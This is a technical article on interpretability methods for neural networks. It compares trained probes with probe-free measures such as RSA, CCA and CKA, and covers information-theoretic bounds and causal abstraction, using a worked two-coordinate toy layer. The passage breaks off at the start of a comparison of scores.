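# Probing and probe-free methods for finding out what neural network layers represent

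## What it means to ask what a layer represents

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds at some point between its input and its output. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers that one part of it computes, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers a property of the inputs, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a photograph contains a lion. Probe-free methods use the same numbers without training a predictor of a chosen property. Some measure distances between the recorded vectors, some pass the vectors through the part of the model that produces its output, and some learn recurring features from them. Researchers using either kind of method tend to report that "this layer represents X", which can mean quite different things.

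A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often thousands in all. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output is good, so whatever the entries in between come to represent is a by-product that nobody chose.

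Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, information that enters early can persist through many layers that don't use it. Finding X at layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that layer 20 computes or uses X.

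### Probes at every layer

Researchers began training classifiers, called probes, on the internal vectors of neural networks around 2015. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) names Köhn and Gupta et al. as perhaps the first to try it, on vectors for single words. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied it systematically to each layer of image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. At layer k, with activation h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, not the network. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

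On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.76 after the seventh and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error fell steadily except for one tiny rise. Training does not explicitly require this pattern, since the training objective applies directly only to the final layer.

The falling error reflects the format of the information, meaning how easily a linear classifier can use it, rather than the amount. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a later layer can't contain more information about the class than an earlier one, because it is computed entirely from the earlier layer's output. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with two versions of one lion photograph, the picture itself and a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout contains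 more information, but a person couldn't use it to recognize the lion in time to escape.

In the same paper, probes on an untrained network with random weights reduced the error on a handwritten-digit task from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score doesn't show that the network learned anything. The paper also describes a deliberately extreme network of 128 layers, with a shortcut around the first half. Probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, although the network as a whole trained without trouble.

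### Decodable, organised around, used

"The layer represents X" may mean that X is *decodable*, so a fitted decoder can recover it from the activations. It may also mean that the layer is *organised around* X, so X accounts for much of the variation in the activations, and inputs with the same value of X lie close together. Or it may mean that the model *uses* X, so removing or changing that information alters the output in the predicted way.

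A layer with two numbers in it is enough to pull these apart. Let s and c each be +1 or −1, independently and with even odds, and let the activation be

h = (s, 3c).

The network's output depends only on s, because its weight on the other coordinate is zero. The activation can be at only four points, the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 6 tall.

- A linear probe with weights (0, 1) recovers c with 100% accuracy, and one with weights (1, 0) does the same for s. Both are decodable.
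- The second coordinate has variance 9 and the first has variance 1, so c accounts for 90% of the spread. Two inputs that differ only in c lie 6 apart, and two that differ only in s lie 2 apart. The layer is organised around c.
- Flipping c leaves the output exactly as it was. Flipping s reverses it. The model uses s and ignores c.

The toy layer also shows that whether a property is decodable depends on the class of decoders allowed. The product of s and c is +1 on one diagonal of the rectangle and −1 on the other. The activation completely determines this product, but no straight line classifies more than three of the four corners correctly, so a linear probe fails where a nonlinear one would succeed.

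*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains an older example of the same kind. A small network takes three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k, a third holds k, and the output depends only on the unit with the full sum. Probes recover i + j and k perfectly from the first and third units, even though those units don't affect the output. The same paper found something similar in BERT, a widely studied language model, after training it to judge how one sentence bears logically on another. Probes recovered the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location tested, but swapping activations between inputs showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer.

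How well decodable directions control a model's predictions seems to depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a concept's parent category is linearly decodable, and then whether the directions found that way control the model's word predictions. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both tests. Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding accuracy, but the directions steered its predictions only weakly.

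Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of "representation" across several fields into three levels: a state carries information, carries it in a form that the system could use, or actually plays a causal role. They put both linear decoding and comparisons of distances on the middle level, since both concern format. The toy layer gives a reason to separate the two, because s and c are equally decodable but the geometry weights them nine to one. Baker and colleagues also deny that the causal level is the best one for every purpose, which seems right. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task needs the information in a convenient form, whether or not the original network used it.

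Damaging a layer badly enough will change the output whatever the layer represented, so a changed output doesn't show that the network uses the represented information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a map of Toronto, which can guide a walk or soak up spilled milk, though only the walk uses what the map represents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that requires two effects. Removing the information should lower performance, and planting it in the activation for an input without the property should make the model more likely to treat that input as having the property.

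### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have argued over the same inference for years. They record activity from a region of the brain and train a linear classifier to tell from the recording what the person was seeing. The recording often comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the inference, which they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, if a researcher can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

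There is a reasonable case for treating information that a linear classifier can decode from a brain region as represented there. A neuron, roughly, adds up weighted inputs, and so does a linear classifier, so a downstream neuron could read whatever the classifier can. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, defend this view and note that researchers sometimes call linearly decodable information "explicit" in the code. But they caution that encoded information might not be used downstream, and that decoding reveals the products of the brain's computation without revealing the process. They also stress that the test data must support the claim being made. A classifier that tells one photograph of a cat from one of a dog would probably succeed on recordings from the retina, so any claim about cats and dogs in general needs to be tested with photographs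 of animals that were not in the training set.

Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ encode the direction of movement, while fewer than half the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by accuracy would put them in the wrong order. Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that an area doesn't represent it. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI of certain areas in macaques, although recordings from single neurons show that those areas represent it strongly.

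Only part of this problem carries over to artificial networks. A voxel averages over a great many neurons, but researchers have far more direct access to a network's internal states than brain imaging allows, as Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The argument that something downstream could do a linear readout is, if anything, stronger for networks, because the next layer usually does begin by multiplying by a matrix. But a probe can still find information that the network doesn't use. In the toy layer, the recording is exact and the next step is linear, yet the probe finds a variable whose weight in that step is zero.

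Inspecting the probe's weights is not enough either. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that contains only noise but still gets a large weight, because the classifier uses it to cancel noise elsewhere. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that when a probe separates true from false statements in a language model, the features that line up with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

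Ritchie and colleagues want researchers to keep decoding, but also to tie the structure of the activity to behaviour through a psychological model, for example by showing that patterns further from the classifier's boundary go with faster responses. People who study artificial networks can use a more direct method, changing the activation and watching the output.

### Working with a probe and without one

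Probes can only find what somebody thought to look for. Belinkov observes that a probing study has to choose its property in advance, which ties it to whatever labelled data exists, often in English, and favours properties that already seemed relevant. A researcher who suspects that the toy layer contains s could train a probe for s and get 100% without learning that c exists. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and needs no labels, would have returned c first.

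But c is the variable the model ignores. A method that drops the researcher's guess still relies on some criterion of importance. Here that criterion is variance, which ranks the toy layer's variables in reverse order of importance. The researcher also still has to work out what a discovered direction means. The argument from unnamed properties is therefore a good reason to search without labels, but it doesn't justify trusting the order of the results.

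A probe may also learn to predict a property itself instead of revealing what the layer represents. Belinkov describes a control task in which Hewitt and Liang gave every word type a random label, so that probes could succeed only by memorising. Nonlinear probes did well on it, which makes their high scores on real properties hard to interpret. In *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) regard uncertainty about whether a result reflects the model or the probe as the main shortcoming of probing internal activations. Methods without a trained classifier avoid this problem, but they still don't show whether the model uses the information that can be decoded from it. Millière calls methods without trained parameters "fundamentally correlational" as well.

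Probes have advantages, though. A probing result is a precise claim about a named property, a named layer and a class of probe, with a score on held-out data, and it can turn out to be false. Probing also takes little compute. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but once they had saved the activations to disk, they could feed a probe the activations for 6,000 images a second.

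The line between probing and probe-free methods is blurry. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies two different techniques as "parameter-free probing". Perturbed masking hides one word of a sentence, then hides a second word as well, and measures how far the model's vector for the first word shifts. It uses many such shifts to reconstruct a grammatical tree without any labels. DirectProbe also trains no classifier, but it groups activations into regions that each hold a single label, so it needs labels just as a probe does. Several methods that nobody would call probes, meanwhile, train a great many parameters. It is therefore more useful to ask what each method fits, and to what data, than whether it is a probe.

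| Method family | What it fits | Target | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | A classifier or regression on frozen activations | A property chosen in advance | One for every training example |
| Label-based clustering (DirectProbe) | Groups of activations | Regions that hold a single label | One for every example |
| Geometric measures (similarity scores, intrinsic dimension) | Usually nothing | None | None, unless the comparison is with a labelled structure |
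| Perturbed masking | Nothing | None | None, except to check the resulting trees |
| Lens (reads a middle layer as scores over the vocabulary) | Nothing, or one map per layer | The model's own output | None |
| Sparse autoencoder (rebuilds activations from a few active features) | A large set of features | The activation itself | None to train, some to name or test the features |
| Verbalizer (a language model that describes an activation) | Usually a language model's weights | Text, or the activation itself | Varies by method |

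Each method's target determines what it would return on the toy layer. A lens that applies the model's own output weights gives s and none of c. A similarity score based on distances mostly reflects c. A sparse autoencoder with room for only one feature would keep c, because dropping c adds nine times as much reconstruction error as dropping s. A supervised probe recovers whichever of the two it is trained to predict.

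## What mathematics says about a trained probe's accuracy

A probe's accuracy depends on the layer it is trained on, the kind of classifier, the amount of training data and how well the property can be predicted from the network's input. Most of the mathematical work on probing tries to isolate the layer's contribution. This is hard because the layer is computed from the input, so it can't contain any information about the property that the input doesn't.

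### The probe and its loss

The linear probe softmax(Wh + b) gives each possible label y a probability q(y | h). Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ q(y | h) over the training examples, where y is the correct label. The loss is in bits, so an example adds 1 bit to the total before averaging if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if it gives it 1/8. Accuracy is a coarser measure because it records only whether the correct label received the highest probability.

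A multilayer probe has further matrices, with a nonlinear function σ between them:

q(y | h) = softmax(Wₘ σ(Wₘ₋₁ ⋯ σ(W₁h)))

The usual σ replaces negative entries with zero. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used probes of this form. For each measurement, they trained 50 versions and kept the one that did best on validation data. A single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough, so using a large multilayer probe requires very few assumptions about the format of the information.

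The loss also has a meaning in information theory. Write Y for the property and R for the layer's activation. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has seen it. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(R; Y). Nobody can compute H(Y | R) directly for a real network, but a probe's expected loss is always equal to H(Y | R) plus a penalty for the mismatch between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

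I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − expected loss.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English parts of speech at 3.61 bits, and their probe predicted them from BERT's activations with a loss of 0.23 bits. Sampling error aside, the activations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

### A perfect probe measures the input

By the data processing inequality, a layer can't hold more information about a property than the network's input does, and under one further assumption it can't hold less either. Let S be the input sentence, and suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Then some function g recovers the sentence from the activations, and the inequality applies in both directions:

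I(S; Y) ≥ I(R; Y) ≥ I(g(R); Y) = I(S; Y)

The first and last terms are the same quantity, so every term between them equals it. The assumption is mild. Because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors of real numbers, two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to have exactly the same vector, ignoring rounding.

An ideal probe would therefore get the same score at every layer and on the raw text. Its accuracy would measure a property of language, such as how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech. Scores differ between layers in real probing studies only because real probes are imperfect.

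Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. They also dismiss the worry that a large probe might have "just learned the task", because in information theory, learning a task from the activations is the same as finding the information there.

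To put the estimates in context, they compared BERT with a control function, which discards part of the activation's information. Theirs kept only the identity of the word and looked up a fixed vector for it. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave more information than the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages, and never more than 9% of the property's entropy. For grammatical relations between words BERT came out ahead in all eleven, by at most about 12%. (Control functions are equivalent to control tasks, which use random labels, as long as the control is randomised, according to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020).)

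Some of the estimated part-of-speech gains were negative, such as −4.2% for Turkish. The true gain in information can't be negative, because the control function only discards information. The estimates were negative because the probe on BERT fell further short of ideal than the probe on the fixed vectors. So even 50 attempts at a large probe did not eliminate the difficulty of reading the activations.

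The argument for using the biggest probe is valid, but it seems to be a better argument against measuring mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues come close to saying this when they acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and recommend that the field work out how to define ease of extraction.

### The case for a simple probe

Researchers who prefer linear probes usually care about how easily a feature can be extracted. Belinkov cites Hupkes and colleagues, who warned that a complex classifier might infer features that the network doesn't use. A more practical worry, which comes from work on control tasks, is that large probes can memorise arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues reply that memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language. That is a fair point about language, but it doesn't help to decide whether the network or the probe did the memorising.

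However, a network may not store everything in a form that suits a linear probe. Its later layers are nonlinear, and several of them together can extract information that no single matrix could. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Choosing a simple probe means guessing the format of the information, so a low score may only mean that the guess was wrong.

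### Usable information

A definition of information that depends on the reader makes this guess explicit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after reading R is the lowest expected loss that the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | R)]

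Here E is the average over examples and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best prediction that the family can make without seeing R, written ∅:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

In the toy layer with activation (s, 3c), the activation determines the product of s and c, so the mutual information between the activation and the product is 1 bit, but the V-information for linear probes is zero. The best a linear probe can do is give both values of the product a probability of 1/2 at every corner of the rectangle, for an average log loss of 1 bit. Accuracy obscures this, since a straight line can still get three of the four corners right. If the next layer adds the product as a third coordinate, the mutual information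 is still 1 bit, but the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

V-information can increase from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues consider this a strength, since decoding a secret message makes it more usable without adding information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that V-information also depends on direction, since a linear probe may predict Y well from R but R badly from Y. In terms of V-information, the falling error that Alain and Bengio measured is a rise in linearly usable information about the class.

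Simple families have a statistical advantage too. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating V-information from N samples. The bound is smaller for simpler families, and for typical families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But no theorem determines the right V. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, to be made for reasons outside the theory. A result such as 0.8 bits therefore means little unless it is reported with the family used, such as linear probes.

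### Information beyond a baseline

Much of what a probe finds may be information that could be predicted from the input alone. Researchers often correct for this by training another probe on a baseline B, typically the fixed vector for the word, and subtracting its score. This subtraction can understate what the layer adds. Suppose that the word alone determines the part of speech for 90% of tokens, and that a layer stores the part of speech only for the other 10%. A probe on the layer will score lower than a probe on the word, even though the layer holds exactly the information that the word lacks.

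Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing, in which both probes get the baseline:

score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

The brackets mean the vectors are joined end to end, with zeros in place of the missing activation. If the score is the negative of the loss, the result estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R), the usable information that R adds to B. A linear probe on the joined vector can only add a score from B to a score from R, so it still misses anything that depends on their interaction.

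The correction changed the results for part of speech, but not for named entities or sentiment. ELMo, an older language model, has a layer of fixed word vectors and two layers above it that take account of context. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about part of speech for the two upper layers. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap between them. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, the apparent fading of part-of-speech information in the later layers was limited to information already available from the word vectors. The rest remained accessible much deeper into the network.

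### Counting the effort

V-information doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best probe in the family. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difficulty by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

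In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. If the first block has t₁ labels and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total length is

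L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations).

A property that the probe learns from a few examples gives a short code, because nearly all the later blocks are cheap.

Take an invented case with 800 labels, half of them "yes" and half "no", and two layers to compare.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total bits | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total bits |
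|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.30 | 30 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.25 | 50 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.20 | 80 | 0.30 | 120 |
| All 800 | | | 260 | | 430 |

Suppose that, after training on all 800 labels, both probes are 97% accurate with a loss of 0.20 bits per label. The layers are tied on accuracy, but layer A has a much shorter code length because its probe was nearly as good after 100 labels as after all 800. If Bob had the finished probe from the start, sending him the labels would take only 800 × 0.20 = 160 bits for either layer. Voita and Titov interpret the bits beyond those 160 as the number needed to describe the probe, which is 100 for layer A and 270 for layer B.

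The accuracies of real layers can be almost as close. On English parts of speech, ELMo's two upper layers had accuracies of 97.5% and 97.3%, with online codes of 96 and 115 kilobits. Changing the random seed reversed the order of the accuracies but not that of the code lengths. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. It gave 85 and 103 kilobits, so the two codes ranked the layers in the same order, although they measure effort quite differently.

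Code length also depends on something arbitrary, the size of the dataset. If Alice had another 8,000 labels to send at 0.20 bits each, both totals in the invented case would grow by 1,600 bits. Layer B's code would then be 9% longer than layer A's instead of 65% longer. Only code lengths from the same dataset are comparable. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, somebody also still has to choose a family of probes.

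Some evidence suggests that the effort needed to extract a property is related to whether the network uses it. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions were more likely to reflect properties with shorter codes. This is only a correlation, but probe accuracy has usually not been correlated with predictions in this way.

### Flexible maps and random networks

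Methods that intervene on the network also require choosing a family of functions. Researchers who use causal abstraction start with an algorithm that the network might be running and look for the part of a layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables. They replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the right part, they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. Most studies use a linear map.

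Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible map and proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
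- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because distinct activations let the map act as a lookup table. It can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. After a swap, it can send the new combination to whichever activation produces the required output, even if the network never computed the variable.

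The last assumption excludes random networks, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but experiments on them gave much the same result. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors both match or both differ. In a small untrained network, the outputs after a swap matched the predictions of an algorithm for this task more than 80% of the time. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. Nonlinear maps fitted an algorithm for naming the recipient almost perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. With linear maps, the fit followed the model's own ability at the task much more closely. The choice of map also changed where a variable seemed to be. In the trained version of the small network, linear maps had trouble with the third layer, while nonlinear maps worked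 about equally well at all three layers.

A nonlinear probe has the same weakness. An untrained network scrambles its input without losing information, so a sufficiently flexible probe can unscramble the input and do the task itself. This preservation of information is also why the data processing inequality becomes an equality.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training on a limited sample will find one that generalises. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps did well on new examples of familiar kinds, but the map failed when the test names differed from the training names. So an ordinary held-out test set isn't a strong enough check on a flexible probe. The test needs to include kinds of input that were absent from training.

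### How many examples a probe needs

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) try to derive from theory how large a probing dataset needs to be. A researcher who wants to compare two layers runs a small pilot study and measures the gap between their scores. If each score is within half that gap of its ideal value, the order of the layers can't reverse, and a generalisation bound gives the number of examples needed to get that close. In their experiments, datasets of the recommended size always had more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

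The recommendation is a useful rule of thumb, but the guarantee behind it doesn't hold. The paper's worked example undercounts the possible probes. It uses 2³² × 4,097, but a probe with 4,097 weights, each of which can take 2³² values, has (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible settings. With the correct count, the bound requires about 73 million examples, rather than about 40,000, to bring a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations within 0.05 of its ideal accuracy. Worst-case bounds like this are far too pessimistic for planning experiments.

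Measured data requirements are much smaller. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on activations from the language model Gemma-3-27B-IT, using between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. The paper scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 conversations. Most probes for harmful replies stopped improving between 110 and 350, and probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 350 or more.

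The difference between the concepts comes mostly from how well a probe transfers between kinds of conversation, not from instruction following being harder to learn. For any one kind of conversation, a probe made half of its eventual gain within about 7 to 11 examples of that kind, whatever the concept. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction following. This is consistent with the failure on unseen names. It also matters for the statistical bounds, which assume that the test data come from the same source as the training data.

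A probe's two classes don't need equal numbers of training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage nearly vanished. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples to detect spam, though the trend wasn't perfectly steady and spam is an easy concept for a modern language model.

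### What accuracy can establish in the ideal case

Suppose data is unlimited, training finds the best probe in the family, and the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. High accuracy then guarantees that the activation carries a minimum amount of information about the property, and that some probe in the family can extract it. For example, if a yes-or-no property is evenly split, 95% accuracy means that the activation carries at least 0.71 of the property's 1 bit. This follows from Fano's inequality, which relates errors to uncertainty. Low accuracy shows only that no probe in this family predicts the property well.

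Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that the layer is organised around the property. If the second coordinate in the toy layer shrinks from 3c to 0.003c, c accounts for almost none of the layer's variation. A linear probe with no penalty on large weights still recovers c every time, by making its weight on that coordinate a thousand times larger.

A probe's accuracy also does not show that the network uses the property, because it depends only on pairs of activations and labels. Replacing the weights of every later layer with random ones would not change those pairs, so it would not change the accuracy, the V-information or the code length.

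## What mathematics says about measures of a layer's geometry

A researcher can describe how a layer's activations are arranged without predicting anything from them. The activations for n inputs form a table X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point, so the table is a cloud of points. Some measures compare two clouds, for example from two layers or two networks. Others describe a single cloud, for example by the number of directions it spreads over. Each comparison measure ignores some differences between clouds, and the choice of which to ignore determines much of its behaviour.

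### Comparing distances between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models but had no way to match voxels to model units. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) instead computed how dissimilar each system's responses were for every pair of n stimuli and arranged the results in an n × n matrix. The matrices have the same size even if one system has 100 voxels and the other 4,096 neurons, so a researcher can compare them entry by entry.

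One of the two matrices can also come from a known variable. In the toy layer (s, 3c), the squared distance between two inputs is 4 if they differ only in s, 36 if they differ only in c and 40 if they differ in both. A matrix for s alone has 4 for every pair that differs in s and 0 for all others. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes the original version of RSA as taking the Spearman correlation between the two matrices' entries above the diagonal, which depends only on the entries' ranks. This correlation is 0.87 for c and exactly 0 for s over the four corners of the toy layer, although a linear probe recovers s perfectly.

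Shifting, rotating or reflecting the cloud leaves every distance unchanged. Enlarging it evenly multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation. These invariances are useful because two networks trained from different random starting weights may arrange their inputs in the same way but along different axes. But stretching the cloud along a single axis changes the score.

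### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is also unaffected by stretching. It finds the direction in X and the direction in Y along which the two sets of activations are most strongly correlated. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one of the layers has no directions left. The similarity score is usually the average of the correlations or of their squares.

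Multiplying the activations X by any invertible matrix A doesn't change this score. A good argument for allowing this is that the next layer, which multiplies X by its weights W, would give exactly the same result from XA if its weights were A⁻¹W. CCA gives the toy layer a score of 1 against s and 1 against c, since each variable correlates perfectly with some direction in the activations.

The rule fails for wide layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that any score with this invariance is useless if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If X and Y have the same width and the n rows of each are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns X into Y, so the two layers must get the same score against any third layer. For the same algebraic reason, a linear probe with as many weights as training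 examples can fit any labels.

CCA also gives directions with almost no variance as much weight as those with the most. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that this makes CCA sensitive to small perturbations when some directions vary far more than others. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) addressed this by first using a singular value decomposition to keep only the largest directions, enough to explain 99% of each layer's variance, and then applying CCA to those. The method also returns the matched directions. When they projected the output of a 512-neuron layer in an image classifier onto its top 25 directions, the network remained nearly as accurate as before, without retraining.

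The 99% cutoff is abrupt, though. In the toy layer, c explains 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions and gives a score of 1 for each variable. If the second coordinate were 9c, it would explain 98.8%, and both scores would still be 1. At 10c, it would explain 99.01%, so the first step would discard s, and the score against s would drop to 0.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that ignores rotation and overall size but not the relative size of directions. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). With the mean of every column subtracted from X and Y, its linear version is

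CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. The same score is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the Gram matrices, which hold the inner products between every pair of inputs. CKA therefore compares patterns of similarity between inputs, much as RSA does.

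If the toy layer's four inputs are ordered so that s = (1, 1, −1, −1) and c = (1, −1, 1, −1), XᵀX has 4 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(4² + 36²) ≈ 36.2.

- With Y = s, YᵀX is (4, 0) and YᵀY is 4, so CKA = 16 / (36.2 × 4) ≈ 0.11.
- With Y = c, YᵀX is (0, 12) and YᵀY is 4, so CKA = 144 / (36.2 × 4) ≈ 0.99.

The model uses s and ignores c. Variance alone produces the difference in scores, as the formula shows when written in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the unit-length patterns that the principal components of X and Y trace across the inputs, with variances λᵢ and μⱼ. Then

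CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

The average squared correlation from CCA sums the same ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² terms but doesn't weight them by variance. If the toy layer's second coordinate is kc, its CKA is 1/√(1 + k⁴) against s and k²/√(1 + k⁴) against c. Both are 0.71 when k = 1, and they swap values when k changes from 3 to 1/3. The output depends only on s, so the model behaves the same for every k.

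Duplicating neurons has the same effect. If nine neurons each hold s alongside the one that holds 3c, both scores are 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that rescaling or duplicating features changes their weight in linear CKA, so even an exact match between two networks in a weaker sense doesn't determine their score.

Kornblith and colleagues weight by variance because gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first, and because networks trained from different starting weights resemble each other mainly in their largest components. They tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from different starting weights. Linear CKA matched layers to their counterparts in the other copies 99.3% of the time, while no variant of CCA exceeded 15.1%, although all the measures did reasonably well on transformers. Variance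 is therefore a good guide to what independently trained networks share, but not to what any one of them uses.

The weighting can also be seen in real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain responses to scenes with the activations of vision and language models. Using CKA instead of RSA raised the apparent alignment of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lowered that of early visual areas. However, the two measures' results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions.

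Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that linear CKA is exactly RSA with squared distances and a cosine comparison, if the researcher first centres the distance matrices so that their rows and columns sum to zero. Without centring, unrelated systems look similar, because distances are never negative and every matrix has zeros on its diagonal. For three points in a plane, Williams reports that the uncentred score can't fall below about 1/3. In the toy example, the uncentred distance matrices of s and c have a cosine of 0.5, even though s and c are independent.

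The scores for the toy layer therefore depend heavily on the measure:

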